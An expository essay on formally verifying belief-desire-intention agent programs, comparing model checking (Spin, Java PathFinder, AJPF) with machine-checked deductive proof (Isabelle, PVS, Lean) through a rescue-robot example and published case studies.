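Under another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent that intends to perform a basic action next does perform it. But when an agent has several intentions, the next action of one may have to wait while the interpreter advances another. Whether the axiom holds then depends on whether the verifier counts the waiting action as one the agent intends to do next. Meyer and colleagues consider the axiom rather strict, since postponing an action may be sensible.

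In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), Michael Wooldridge calls a theory computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete computational model. He argues that a theory needs this grounding if people want to claim that it expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. The earlier logics may still be good accounts of what a rational agent should be like, and Cohen and Levesque presented theirs partly as an approximate theory of human action. But before applying a theorem from one of these logics to a program, a verifier has to show that the program satisfies that logic's axioms.

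There are several ways to make this connection. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, according to *Wooldridge – modelling multi-agent systems*, Wooldridge started with a simple model of a multi-agent system and based logics of time and belief on the histories it produces when it runs. *Toward a programming theory for rational agents* develops an agent programming language and a logic for verifying programs written in it, and relates the two mathematically. In his thesis *GROVE*, Leask concentrates on how agents revise their intentions, and defines an agent in terms of constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of its plans.

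Researchers can also compare an existing language with an existing logic. Meyer and colleagues report that Hindriks and co-workers found an almost perfect match between GOAL and Cohen and Levesque's logic, except that GOAL can't express the persistence of intentions. This exception matters a great deal for verification, because persistence is the part of the theory that specifies when an agent may give up an intention.

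The logic KARO handles persistence by giving the agent an agenda of actions to which it has committed. Special actions add items to the agenda or remove them, but an agent can't remove an action that it still intends. To see whether the lifter remains committed, a verifier can examine its current agenda, whereas Cohen and Levesque's definition refers to a future that may be infinite. Meyer and colleagues regard KARO's approach as much closer to something a machine could compute. However, KARO still defines belief by an accessibility relation between worlds, so someone would have to ground its beliefs separately.

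### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper deals with a single agent. In a team, one agent may have beliefs about what another believes, and a specification may depend on them. Suppose the searcher has found the person at `(1,1)` and sent its message. The rescue service might allow it to leave only if it believes that the lifter has the location:

`B_searcher B_lifter at(human,1,1)`

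The searcher's record of sending the message isn't enough to justify the belief, but an acknowledgement from the lifter would be. The lifter can't be sure that the searcher received the acknowledgement, so it also needs a reply if its next step depends on whether the searcher knows that help is coming.

Such beliefs greatly increase the number of situations that a verifier may have to consider. Three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person is in a certain square, whether the rubble is clear and whether the radio works, allow 2³ = 8 states of the world. Under the possible-worlds rule, an agent's beliefs about these facts correspond to the set of states it considers possible. There are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 such sets, excluding the empty set, which would make the agent's beliefs contradictory. Each of the 8 actual states can occur with any of the 255 sets for the searcher and any of the 255 for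 the lifter, which makes 8 × 255² = 520,200 combinations. A fourth fact raises the total to almost 69 billion.

| What the verifier counts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | 8 | 16 |
| Sets of states that one agent may consider possible | 255 | 65,535 |
| State of the world and the beliefs of two agents | 520,200 | 68,717,379,600 |
| The same, if agents can only store each fact as true, false or absent | 5,832 | 104,976 |

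In about three-quarters of the 520,200 combinations, at least one robot has ruled out the actual state of the world and so has a false belief. If the verifier could assume that all beliefs were true, 131,072 combinations would remain.

The last row of the table is much smaller because a simple belief base has only three options for each fact, which gives 27 combinations for three facts. It can't represent a belief such as "either the rubble is clear or the radio is broken" unless the agent also believes one of the two. Using stored entries makes verification easier partly because the agent can represent fewer beliefs.

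None of these totals includes beliefs about beliefs. If the searcher also has beliefs about what the lifter believes, each possible situation combines a state of the world with a set of states that the lifter considers possible. With three facts, there are 8 × 255 = 2,040 such situations. The searcher may consider any non-empty set of them possible, which gives 2²⁰⁴⁰ − 1 sets, a number with 615 digits, and this covers only one level of nesting for one agent.

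These counts include every combination the logic allows, and a particular program may reach only a tiny fraction of them. If no plan in the searcher's program creates a belief about the lifter's beliefs, nesting adds nothing to the verifier's search. But the verifier has to work out which combinations the program can reach, and the number of paths through them also grows as plans fail and the agent tries others.

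### What each approach tries to remove

Model checking the agent's own program mainly addresses the grounding problem. The checker looks up `B p` in the agent's stored beliefs, so it doesn't have to invent possible worlds, and it doesn't attribute conclusions to the agent that the program never draws. Deductive proof can also start from the program, but its particular advantage is that it can handle the growth in states without visiting each one.

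Another approach replaces belief with knowledge and defines it from outside the agent, using the system states that the agent can't tell apart. This makes the possible worlds states of the system and rules out false beliefs by definition, although logical omniscience remains. Some people would specify only observable behaviour, without mental operators. This avoids side effects, nested beliefs and the hidden mental states of other parties, but the specification can't distinguish the searcher that left because of a broken sensor from the one that left because of a programming mistake.

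## The case for model checking the agent's own program

A BDI program stores its beliefs, goals, plans and intentions as data, so a model checker that runs the program can read them. Rafael Bordini, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Michael Wooldridge and their colleagues have built verification tools this way since 2003. They argue that anyone who hands decisions to a machine needs to know why it acts as well as what it does, and that the program already contains the reasons. For every possible run in which the searcher leaves the disaster area, a checker can read what it believed when it left.

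Dennis and colleagues also propose proving that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. They think nobody can guarantee the latter for a robot in the real world, because the proof would depend on assumptions about the world hidden in a model's code. Checking the agent's choices involves only a finite program. It also resembles how people judge a human pilot's decisions, by the information the pilot had. A robot can pass this check and still do harm if its sensors are wrong, so claims about the world need a further argument.

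### Translating AgentSpeak for existing checkers

Existing model checkers couldn't process agent languages, so the first tools translated agent programs into languages the checkers accepted. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues review this work, which appeared between 2003 and 2006, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. Their software translates an AgentSpeak program into either Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin, or Java, which the model checker Java PathFinder (JPF) can analyse.

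Promela has no text strings or lists of unlimited length, so the translator gives every name in the program a number and keeps beliefs, percepts, events and messages in queues of fixed size. Each plan body becomes a procedure with a counter for the next step. The user must set limits in advance, including on the number of beliefs, waiting events and active plans. The team called this restricted language AgentSpeak(F). If an agent exceeds the limit on active plans, an assertion fails and the verification stops, so the checker doesn't skip those runs without warning.

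One turn of the agent's cycle becomes four indivisible steps: reading a message, revising beliefs, choosing a plan for an event and advancing an intention. Spin tries every interleaving of different agents' steps, which covers agents that run at different speeds.

The translation must also define each attitude in terms of the queues. An agent believes a statement if the statement is in its belief base. It intends any achievement goal that appears in one of its stacks of plans, including stacks that are waiting for a subplan. It desires whatever it intends, plus any new goal still waiting in the event queue. With these definitions, a formula about beliefs and intentions becomes an ordinary temporal formula about the contents of queues, and Spin can check it.

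The team tried this on two cleaning robots on a five-by-five grid. Robot r1 looks for garbage and carries it to r2, which burns it. The checker found a run that violates a seemingly obvious requirement, that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its own position, there will eventually be garbage at r2's position. After r1 drops the last piece beside r2, r2 may burn it before r1 has revised its beliefs. r1 then briefly believes in garbage that no longer exists, and no more will ever arrive. The requirement was wrong because it didn't allow for beliefs that are briefly out of date. A tester could easily miss this run because it depends on the order of two steps at the end of the job.

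### One interpreter layer for many languages

There are many agent languages, and writing a translator for each is slow and error-prone. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a common foundation, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a collection of Java classes that represent beliefs, goals, intentions and plans, together with the rules that agent languages commonly use to update them. A developer builds an interpreter for a language by choosing rules and arranging them into a cycle. The researchers built one for GOAL in about two weeks and one for SAAPL, a smaller language, in one week. They also verified a system whose agents were written in three different languages.

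The checker that works with this layer is Agent JPF, or AJPF. It works as follows:

1. The agent's program runs in its AIL interpreter, and the interpreter runs inside JPF's own Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs.
2. Whenever the run could continue in more than one way, perhaps because either of two agents could act next, JPF saves the state, follows one continuation and later comes back for the others.
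3. AJPF turns the negation of the required property into a Büchi automaton, a small abstract machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the property.
4. After each full turn of an agent's cycle, AJPF looks up the beliefs, goals and other items that the property mentions, and moves the automaton on accordingly.
5. If program and automaton return to a combination of states they have been in before, the run can repeat that loop forever. A loop that the automaton accepts is a counterexample. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds.

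The fifth step allows the checker to refute an "eventually" property, which no finite test can do. A lifter trying to raise an immovable slab will keep trying forever, but each failed lift leaves its memory unchanged, so the checker finds the loop after a short search. It then reports that the lifter may never believe the person is free.

The 2011 team reduced the number of states by making JPF ignore data that don't affect the agent's behaviour, such as counters kept for statistics, and treat long stretches of interpreter code as single steps. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues' earlier paper, *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (2008), measured the effect on an agent that had to pick up an object. Unmodified JPF needed 11,080 states and just over seven minutes, while AJPF needed 11 states and four seconds.

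The drawback of this saving is that AJPF doesn't check properties in the middle of a cycle. Suppose a robot deletes its old position and adds the new one within the same cycle. A requirement that the robot always have a belief about its position would pass, even though it briefly had none. Bordini and colleagues leave it to users to make sure their properties don't depend on such moments.

### Branching on every percept

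The searcher can come to believe that a person is in its square only through its sensors. If the checker supplied no percepts, it would explore only the runs in which the searcher sees nobody. If it supplied percepts from a simulated building, the result would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

Dennis and colleagues instead read the program and its interface to list the percepts that could arrive, then connect the agent to an artificial environment that picks from the list at random. JPF follows every outcome of each random choice. Each time the searcher consults its sensors, it either sees a person or doesn't. JPF therefore checks runs in which the searcher never sees anyone, and runs in which a faulty sensor reports a person who isn't there. If the list of percepts is complete, a property that holds in every run holds whatever the sensor does.

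The number of branches grows quickly. The same paper describes an agent for adaptive cruise control that receives four yes-or-no percepts: whether the distance to the car in front is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. That makes 16 combinations each time the percepts can change. A second version, which can change lanes, has seven percepts and 128 combinations. For the first version, AJPF established that the car accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe:

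`□ (A_car accelerate → B_car safe)`

Some of the 16 combinations look impossible, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. If an agent misbehaves only when it receives an impossible combination, the checker raises a false alarm. Dennis and colleagues reply that a broken sensor might report both actions. A verifier who wants to exclude a combination writes the exclusion into the formula as an assumption, which readers of the result can see and dispute.

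### What "believes", "has goal" and "intends" mean to the checker

AJPF's property language combines the usual temporal operators with five operators that refer to the agents and their environment. Dennis and colleagues' 2011 paper defines them as tests on the state of the system at one moment:

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| `B_a f` | f follows from agent a's beliefs, according to the interpreter of a's language |
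| `G_a f` | f is among a's goals |
| `I_a f` | f is among a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
| `A_a f` | The last action that changed the environment was f, performed by a |
| `P f` | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

When the lifter adopts the goal of freeing the person, `G_lifter free(human)` becomes true at once, but `I_lifter free(human)` becomes true only when the interpreter has picked a plan. A goal for which the lifter has no applicable plan never becomes an intention. This notion of intention is much simpler than the philosophers' notion of commitment. The operator means that the agent has a plan for the goal now, and a requirement that the intention persist needs temporal operators.

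The tool's definition of belief changed between 2008 and 2011. In 2008, `B_a f` was true only if f was an entry in the belief base, but by 2011 it was true of anything the interpreter could derive from the entries. This matters for the searcher, which never stores the belief that the area is empty. Instead, the interpreter derives that belief from a rule in the searcher's program when the searcher believes every square is empty. Under the older definition, a searcher that had correctly checked all nine squares would not have believed the area was empty, and it would have violated the requirement about leaving.

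In this language, B applies only to a single positive statement. A verifier can write `¬B p`, meaning that the agent lacks the belief p, but not `B ¬p`, meaning that it believes p is false. To express a belief that p is false, the program needs a separate entry, such as the searcher's record that a square is empty. Dennis and colleagues introduce their method with the safety requirement `□ B_agent ¬bad`, but describe it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is `□ ¬B_agent bad`. Only the second formula fits their tool's grammar, and it is much weaker, because an agent with no information satisfies it. The older AgentSpeak translation treated the two as equivalent because it counted everything absent from the belief base as believed false.

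### Checking the two robots

The first property Dennis and colleagues verified for the searcher was the requirement about leaving. AJPF ran the program with random percepts and found no run in which the robot believed it could leave without believing either that it had found someone or that the area was empty. This rules out the programming mistake described earlier, but not a departure caused by a dead sensor, because in that case the robot reasons correctly from the percepts it received.

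The second property concerns thoroughness. If the searcher never believes that it sees a person, then for each square it will at some time believe that it is there:

`(□ ¬B_searcher human) → (◇ B_searcher at(0,0) ∧ ... ∧ ◇ B_searcher at(2,2))`

The dots stand for the other seven squares. The brackets around the first part are important. Dennis and colleagues print the expanded formula with the □ outside the whole implication, which would mean that whenever the robot doesn't see a person, it will go on to visit all nine squares. A robot that finds the person in the second square and leaves would violate that, so they presumably intended the version given here. Model checking reveals such a slip only if the program happens to violate the wrong formula.

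For the lifter, AJPF can't establish that it will eventually believe the person is free. Among the random percepts there is always a run in which the sensors never report that the rubble is clear. The team instead verified that if the lifter believes a person is at some location, it will eventually either intend to free the person or believe the person is free already:

`B_lifter human(X,Y) → ◇ (I_lifter free(human) ∨ B_lifter free(human))`

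This is a good argument for including intentions in the specification. The program controls whether the robot takes on the task, but not whether the rubble ever clears. A specification that mentioned only results would have to either require something the program can't guarantee or leave out the lifter's part.

### Combining results about single agents

A checker that runs both robots together has to check every combination of their states. If the searcher alone can reach 1,000 states and the lifter 100, there may be as many as 100,000 combinations, compared with 1,100 states in total when each robot runs alone. Dennis and colleagues (2011) measured this growth on simulated auctions and on a scheme where a manager agent offers tasks to other agents. In both cases, the number of states rose exponentially with the number of agents.

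For the rescue team, Dennis and colleagues therefore check each robot separately, with random messages as well as random percepts, and join the results by ordinary logic:

1. AJPF checks the searcher alone. Whenever it believes it has found someone, it eventually believes that it has sent the location to the lifter.
2. The verifier assumes that the radio works. Whenever the searcher believes it has sent the message, the lifter eventually believes that it has received it.
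3. AJPF checks the lifter alone. Whenever it believes it has received the message, it eventually believes that the person is free.
4. It follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free.

An automatic theorem prover confirmed the last step. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is attractive because the theorem itself includes the dependence on the radio.

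The third step is true of a simple lifter that concludes that the person is free once it has moved some rubble. For a lifter that keeps going until its sensors report success, the verifier must also assume that whenever the robot intends to free the person, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. This assumes much of what one would have liked to prove, and it is false if the robot meets a slab it can't move, but the assumption is explicit in the theorem.

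Separate checks also depend on knowing which messages can arrive. In a study of satellites flying in formation, the team identified the possible messages by reading the other agents' programs. They point out that the results don't cover unknown agents, corrupted messages or agents that lie. If someone later changed the searcher to send a new kind of message, they would have to verify the lifter again with that message included.

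### An error that testing had missed

The satellite study is the best evidence for the method, because the developers had not written the code with verification in mind. An agent on each satellite decided how to take up a position and what to do if a thruster failed. The developers had tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware faults, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course by hand.

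Model checking then exposed situations for which the working program had no suitable plan. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that it had successfully repaired was reported broken again. Such cases arise when information changes quickly, and the random percepts produced them automatically. The programmers added plans for them. One study can't show how often this happens, or whether a few more days of testing would have found the same gaps.

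The study also shows that, in practice, a team may not be able to check every possible percept. Using AJPF, the team established that the satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position even if a thruster broke, assuming that its planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeeded. But they let only one of the three thrusters break. When they tried to add the assumptions for the other two, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. They list the percepts they used for each result, so readers can see the restriction, but they chose the percepts by hand and acknowledge that automation would help ensure that nobody overlooks an input.

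### How long the checks take

The figures below come from the AgentSpeak translation, the 2011 account of AJPF and the satellite study. The satellite runs are older than the paper's 2018 date suggests, since the team used a dual-core laptop with an operating system from 2012.

| What was checked | Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robots | Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| Cleaning robots | JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
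| Cleaning robots, rewritten in Gwendolen | AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |
| One satellite, no thruster failures | AJPF | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | AJPF | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | AJPF | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Formation leader, one formation | AJPF | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| Formation leader, changing formation | AJPF | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

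The two satellite rows with failures report different properties. For the satellite with three thrusters that could fail, the team proved only that it would eventually believe either that it was in position or that a thruster was broken.

These are small numbers of states for model checking, but each one takes a long time to produce. In the cleaning example, Spin handled about 5,000 states a second and JPF between three and four. AJPF needed only a tenth as many states as JPF but took more than a second for each. Dennis and colleagues found that the time per state rose when the agent had to do a lot of logical derivation to work out what it believed.

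Uncertainty about the environment also slows model checking. When Bordini and colleagues put the garbage in fixed places instead of scattering it randomly, JPF's time fell from almost 19 hours to 77 seconds. Mentioning mental states in a property adds little work by comparison. In the 2011 experiments with three bidding agents, the number of states ranged from 79 to 294 depending on the property, and most of the variation came from the temporal operators.

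Checking can be much faster when the input is an abstract model. *TraceFix* (2026) reports checks on models of the protocols agents use to coordinate. The smallest model, for three agents in a software release pipeline, had 30 states, and the largest, for seven agents carrying out a survey, had 7.7 million. Half the checks took less than a second and none took more than a minute, so the largest ran at over 100,000 states a second. Newer computers account for some of the difference from AJPF. But these models describe channels and locks, with no beliefs, goals or plans, so the result doesn't show that anyone could check a full agent program at that speed.

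### Limits and replies

Each language's interpreter determines what counts as a belief, so the same formula can mean different things for two agents on the same team that are written in different languages. One interpreter may apply rules to the stored entries while another only looks them up. The tool's designers regard this as a strength because the checker uses the same notion of belief as the agent does when it chooses a plan. This does help explain the agent's choices, but a person who reads "the robot believes the area is empty" in a safety report needs to see the rule behind that belief.

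If a company runs its agents on a language's original interpreter but uses AJPF to verify them on an AIL version, the two interpreters may behave differently. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that they had not proved their AIL versions equivalent to the published definitions, though they considered such proofs feasible. The problem is smaller for Gwendolen, which grew out of the design of the AIL. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF checks the code a Gwendolen agent will run during operation, and does so offline, so the check doesn't affect the agent's performance.

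The properties are propositional, so they can't contain "for every square". The verifier has to list the squares, and a result for nine squares implies nothing about sixteen. Properties also can't include one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues explain that agent languages don't usually implement full logics of belief, so a richer property language would often have nothing in the program to refer to. This justifies the limit for the searcher, whose program has no beliefs about the lifter's beliefs, but it doesn't help a rescue service that wants to require such beliefs.

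The search also needs a finite number of different states. A lifter can repeat the same lift forever and meet this condition, unless it counts its attempts, because each new total is a new state. A verifier can tell JPF to ignore a counter that only the interpreter uses. If the agent's plans use the count, for example to give up after ten attempts, JPF has to track it, and the verifier must make sure it has an upper limit.

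Speed remains the most serious practical obstacle, as the tool's designers acknowledge. In 2011 they blamed JPF's slow virtual machine and the extra layer of interpretation, and noted that other checkers for agent languages had similar delays. Checking agents one at a time reduces the work, as does slicing, which removes parts of a program that can't affect the property being checked. The team has also used AJPF to generate a model of the agent and export it to a faster checker, such as Spin or MCMAS. This loses some of the original advantage, because the faster checker examines the exported model instead of the program itself, so its result is only as reliable as that model.

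## The case for proving agent programs correct

Deductive proof is attractive mainly because one argument can cover a grid of any size. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues explain in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the program, but a verifier can prove many properties of runs by examining the program's actions one at a time.

Long proofs are easy to get wrong, so verifiers check them with proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL. According to *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), software can create a theorem in Isabelle only by applying inference rules, starting from a small kernel of trusted axioms. A faulty search procedure may fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a theorem that doesn't follow from those axioms. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided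 Tree Search* (2026) notes that engineers have used Isabelle/HOL to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

Jensen's 2022 work applies the same proof assistant to cognitive agents. The aim is to prove a theorem about what an agent believes and wants in all its runs, with a machine checking every step.

### Goals as descriptions of a result

Jensen's agents are written in GOAL, which de Boer and colleagues designed to close the gap between agent logics and agent languages. They attributed the gap to different meanings of "goal". In the logics, a goal describes a state for the agent to reach, while in languages such as AgentSpeak it is a task built out of actions. A goal in GOAL is a formula that describes the desired state, and the agent has no library of plans.

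The agent's belief base and goal base both contain formulas of propositional logic, which combines simple facts using words such as "and", "or" and "not". Jensen requires the beliefs to be consistent, and each goal to be achievable and not already follow from the beliefs. Achievable here means only that the goal isn't a contradiction, so a physically impossible goal, such as lifting an immovable slab, still counts.

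Two definitions then determine what the agent believes and wants:

- `B φ` is true if φ follows from the belief base.
- `G φ` is true if φ does not follow from the belief base and some single entry in the goal base implies φ.

In De Boer and colleagues' example, an agent has two separate goals, to be at home (p) and to be at the movies (q). `G p` and `G q` are both true, because each goal has its own entry in the agent's goal base. `G (p ∧ q)` is false, because neither entry implies that the agent is in both places. The agent can therefore pursue the goals at different times, even though it can't achieve them together. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, p and q would both hold in every goal world, so the agent would also have the impossible goal of being in both places at once.

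A programmer who wants both results together writes them as one entry. De Boer and colleagues' shopping agent has one such entry, the goal of having bought two books. Once it believes that it has bought the first (p), `G p` becomes false by the first half of the definition. The agent then won't buy a second copy, because its rules for finding and paying for a book apply only while it has the goal of having bought that book. It still has the goal of having bought the second book (q) and the goal of having bought both ("p and q").

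| Goal base | Belief base | Has goal p? | Has goal q? | Has goal "p and q"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p; q | Empty | Yes | Yes | No |
| p ∧ q | Empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p ∧ q | p | No | Yes | Yes |
| q | p | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows the agent with separate goals after it has come to believe p and the interpreter has deleted the entry p. If this agent later stops believing p, it doesn't regain the goal. The agent in the third row would regain it, because its entry "p and q" still implies p.

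These definitions also avoid the side-effect problem. A patient's goal of having a tooth filled doesn't logically imply pain, and her belief that fillings hurt is in the belief base, so pain never becomes a goal. But logical omniscience remains, because `B φ` holds for everything that follows from the belief base. The GOAL interpreter evaluates belief queries with a search like that of the logic-programming language Prolog, which may not find every consequence. Someone has to make sure that the interpreter and the logic give the same results for the program in question.

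### One proof for every GOAL program

A GOAL program is a set of conditional actions, each of which pairs an action with a condition on the mental state. A basic action changes the beliefs, and the interpreter then deletes any goals that the agent now believes it has achieved. The actions "adopt" and "drop" add and remove goals. Unless the programmer uses "drop", the agent is blindly committed, meaning that it keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it.

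A Hoare triple expresses this precisely. It has the form `{φ} a {ψ}`, which means that if φ is true before the agent attempts action a, then ψ is true afterwards. If the agent can't perform the action, nothing changes, and ψ must be true in the unchanged state. For every action except "drop", the following holds:

`{G φ} a {B φ ∨ G φ}`

The proof is short:

1. The agent has the goal φ, so some entry in its goal base implies φ.
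2. If the action leads the interpreter to delete that entry, the agent now believes the entry, and therefore also believes φ.
3. If the entry is still there, the agent either believes φ or, by the definition of G, still has it as a goal.

The argument also covers programs that nobody has written yet, because it does not rely on enumerating states or on the details of a particular program. A model checker could confirm the property for only one program at a time. Dastani and Meyer (2010), in *Correctness of Multi-Agent Programs*, pursue results of this kind for a simple BDI language with planning rules. They connect a logic of belief, goals and time directly to the rules by which programs run, so a theorem about commitment applies to every agent written in the language.

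Jensen proved in Isabelle that the rules for deriving triples are sound, meaning that they never derive a false one, but not that they are complete, meaning that every true triple has a derivation. De Boer and colleagues proved on paper that their rules are complete, provided that the user's axioms about basic actions are complete. In *A verification logic for goal agents*, Hindriks later worked towards a logic that fully characterises GOAL programs.

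### From single actions to whole runs

The language determines how actions affect goals, but the user has to specify how each basic action affects beliefs. Effect axioms describe what changes, such as the agent believing it is in the drop zone after going there, and frame axioms describe what stays the same, such as the agent still believing it is holding a block after moving.

A run is an infinite sequence of mental states and scheduled actions. If the agent can't perform a scheduled action, it skips the action and its mental state stays the same. A run is fair if every action is scheduled infinitely often. Without this condition, an agent next to a block could keep trying to put down a block it isn't holding, and never pick one up.

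Suppose the verifier wants to prove that an agent which believes it is next to a block, and not holding one, will eventually believe that it is holding it. Call the first situation φ and the second ψ. The proof has three steps:

1. Show that every action, attempted when φ is true and ψ is false, either leaves φ true or makes ψ true.
2. Show that at least one action, here picking up the block, always makes ψ true in that situation.
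3. Fairness guarantees that this action gets a turn. If ψ hasn't already become true by then, φ is still true, so the action makes ψ true.

Only the first two steps depend on the program, and both are lists of triples. Jensen proved in Isabelle that the third step works for any agent in the framework. These results can be chained, so if φ leads to χ and χ leads to ψ, then φ leads to ψ, and the agent satisfies `□ (φ → ◇ψ)`.

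The fairness condition needs checking against the interpreter, though. In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, Jensen explains that GOAL selects the first applicable rule by default. If the first rule in a program always applies, the interpreter never selects the second, and a proof that relies on the second rule being selected doesn't describe what the agent does.

### Fetching one block

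Blocks World for Teams is a simulated environment in which agents collect coloured blocks from different rooms in a set order. Jensen's 2022 example has one agent and one block. The agent starts in the drop zone with the goal `collect`, and the theorem is that it will eventually believe that it has achieved this goal. Five actions lead there:

| What the agent believes beforehand | Action | What it believes afterwards |
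|---|---|---|
| It is in the drop zone | Go to the room | It is in the room |
| It is in the room but not at the block | Go to the block | It is at the block |
| It is at the block | Pick up | It is holding the block |
| It is in the room and holding the block | Go to the drop zone | It is in the drop zone |
| It is in the drop zone and holding the block | Put down | It has collected the block |

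The first three actions also require that the agent doesn't believe it is holding a block. Each row becomes one "leads to" result, and chaining the five results proves the theorem. The fourth row shows why frame axioms are necessary. The effect axiom establishes only that the agent believes it is in the drop zone, so without a frame axiom the agent might no longer believe it is holding the block.

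The user could also write contradictory axioms, which would make any statement provable. Jensen therefore requires a proof that at least one way of updating the beliefs satisfies all the axioms. This proof alone is lengthy, even for an agent that fetches one block.

The general framework is about 2,400 lines of Isabelle code, which others can reuse, and the example adds another 1,100. Isabelle checks the framework in a few seconds and the example in about a minute on a laptop. Most of the effort is human. Jensen describes proving properties of agents by hand as potentially "quite tedious" and notes that Isabelle's built-in automation isn't suited to the structures involved.

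That is a lot of work for an agent with only one useful action at each step. A model checker could explore the same sequence almost immediately. The example also doesn't demonstrate the main advantage of deduction. The logic is propositional, like AJPF's property language, so the verifier needs separate symbols for each room and block. Adding a second block would require new axioms and a longer proof. Jensen acknowledges in an earlier paper that the propositional framework resembles model checking in many ways, and calls the possible advantages of a richer logic speculative. The results that do cover unlimited cases, such as the commitment rule, are about the language and the framework. They are valuable because verifiers can reuse them, but they don't establish that a particular robot will finish its job.

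### Percepts turned into effects

Jensen's earlier paper describes how to turn GOAL code into the axioms that a proof needs. In the running program, the action of going to a room has no specified effect on the agent's beliefs. Separate rules process the percepts. They delete the belief that the agent is in the old room when the sensors stop reporting that room, and add the belief that it is in the new room when the sensors report the new one. The programmer labels these rules with the action's name, and the translation merges them into an effect axiom, under which the agent believes it is in the new room as soon as it has moved.

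The proof therefore assumes that the agent's sensors always report the expected result. If the position sensor fails, the real agent never gains the new belief it has in the proof. AJPF, by contrast, explores a separate branch for each possible percept.

Jensen lists four assumptions behind the translation: only one agent acts, each action has a fixed outcome, the agent has complete knowledge of the initial state, and actions take no time. An agent in this environment can't see the blocks in a room until it enters, so Jensen wrote their locations into its initial beliefs. Doing the same for the searcher would mean telling it in advance where the person is buried.

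Because each action has a fixed outcome in a given mental state, the model can't represent the lifter failing twice and succeeding the third time unless the robot's beliefs record its attempts. A verifier could prove that the lifter will eventually believe the person is free by writing an effect axiom under which lifting always clears the rubble. Isabelle would check the proof correctly, but the axiom would be false for a heavy slab. The framework also can't model incoming messages, because it assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state.

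Isabelle also doesn't check the translation. Jensen hadn't fully automated it, and the 2022 work starts from a simplified description of a real program without formalising the translation. A mistake in the translation could therefore result in a correct theorem about the wrong agent.

### Agents that inform each other

Some of these limits come from Jensen's framework, not from deduction itself. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002) had already handled communication between agents in *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*, which encodes their language, CASL, in PVS, another proof assistant. Jensen reports finding no earlier work that used proof assistants to verify agents, although Jensen's paper cites theirs.

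CASL describes the world using situations, each a starting point followed by a history of actions. The situation `do(a,s)` results when an agent performs action a in situation s. For each fact that can change, one axiom specifies exactly which actions make it true or false, so the user doesn't have to write separate frame axioms.

Messages are actions too. An "inform" action adds to the recipient's knowledge, and a "request" action adds to its goals. The searcher's message could therefore change the lifter's mental state within the model. CASL also has variables, so a requirement can refer to every square without listing each one.

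In the 2002 version of CASL, an agent only ever adds to its knowledge and never discovers that it was mistaken. A searcher that wrongly recorded a square as empty couldn't correct the error. CASL also defines knowledge by the situations that the agent considers possible, which brings back logical omniscience. Shapiro and colleagues write the agents' behaviour in ConGolog, a language with loops, choices and parallel processes, but they use it mainly for specification. A theorem about a CASL specification would still need to be linked to the software on the robot.

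They specified a system for scheduling meetings, but the proof they describe in detail is again about the language. It establishes that every CASL specification with only bounded loops terminates. In *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, Shapiro went further by specifying three multi-agent systems and proving some of their properties. The thesis also provides a way to verify ConGolog programs part by part.

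Alechina and colleagues (2010) worked instead with simpleAPL, a simplified version of the programming language 3APL. Jensen explains that simpleAPL agents act on plans and planning rules, whereas a GOAL agent chooses its next action afresh in each state. A proof about a simpleAPL agent therefore also has to account for the steps remaining in its plans.

### Code that runs and proofs that machines write

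More recently, in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) tried to bring the proof closer to the running code. Their software translates programs written in a language called Soda into Scala for execution and into the proof assistant Lean for proofs. Their example is a market in which a trusted mediator transfers items and money between agents. They prove that replacing an entry in a list doesn't change the list's length, which helps to show that a sale neither creates nor destroys items.

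The proof uses induction to cover lists of every length. An empty list has nothing to replace. In any other list, either the first entry changes or the change happens in the rest of the list, which is shorter and already covered. The simplest definition of length suits the proof but would crash on a list of 10,000 entries, so Mendez and Kampik also prove that a more efficient definition gives the same answer.

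The proof covers unlimited cases in executable code, but the property is weak, because a faulty sale that overwrote one item with a copy of another would also preserve the length. The market agents have no beliefs or goals in the model, and Mendez and Kampik leave agents' reasoning loops to future work. The Lean proofs also don't cover Java libraries, including the one that handles communication between the agents.

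Language models might reduce the labour of writing proofs. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) connects an AI agent to Isabelle so that it can edit proof files, search for known facts and inspect unfinished proofs. Its experiments are on programming language theory, and recent work on machine-written proofs doesn't yet seem to cover BDI programs. If that changes, verifiers won't have to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks a machine-written proof like any other.

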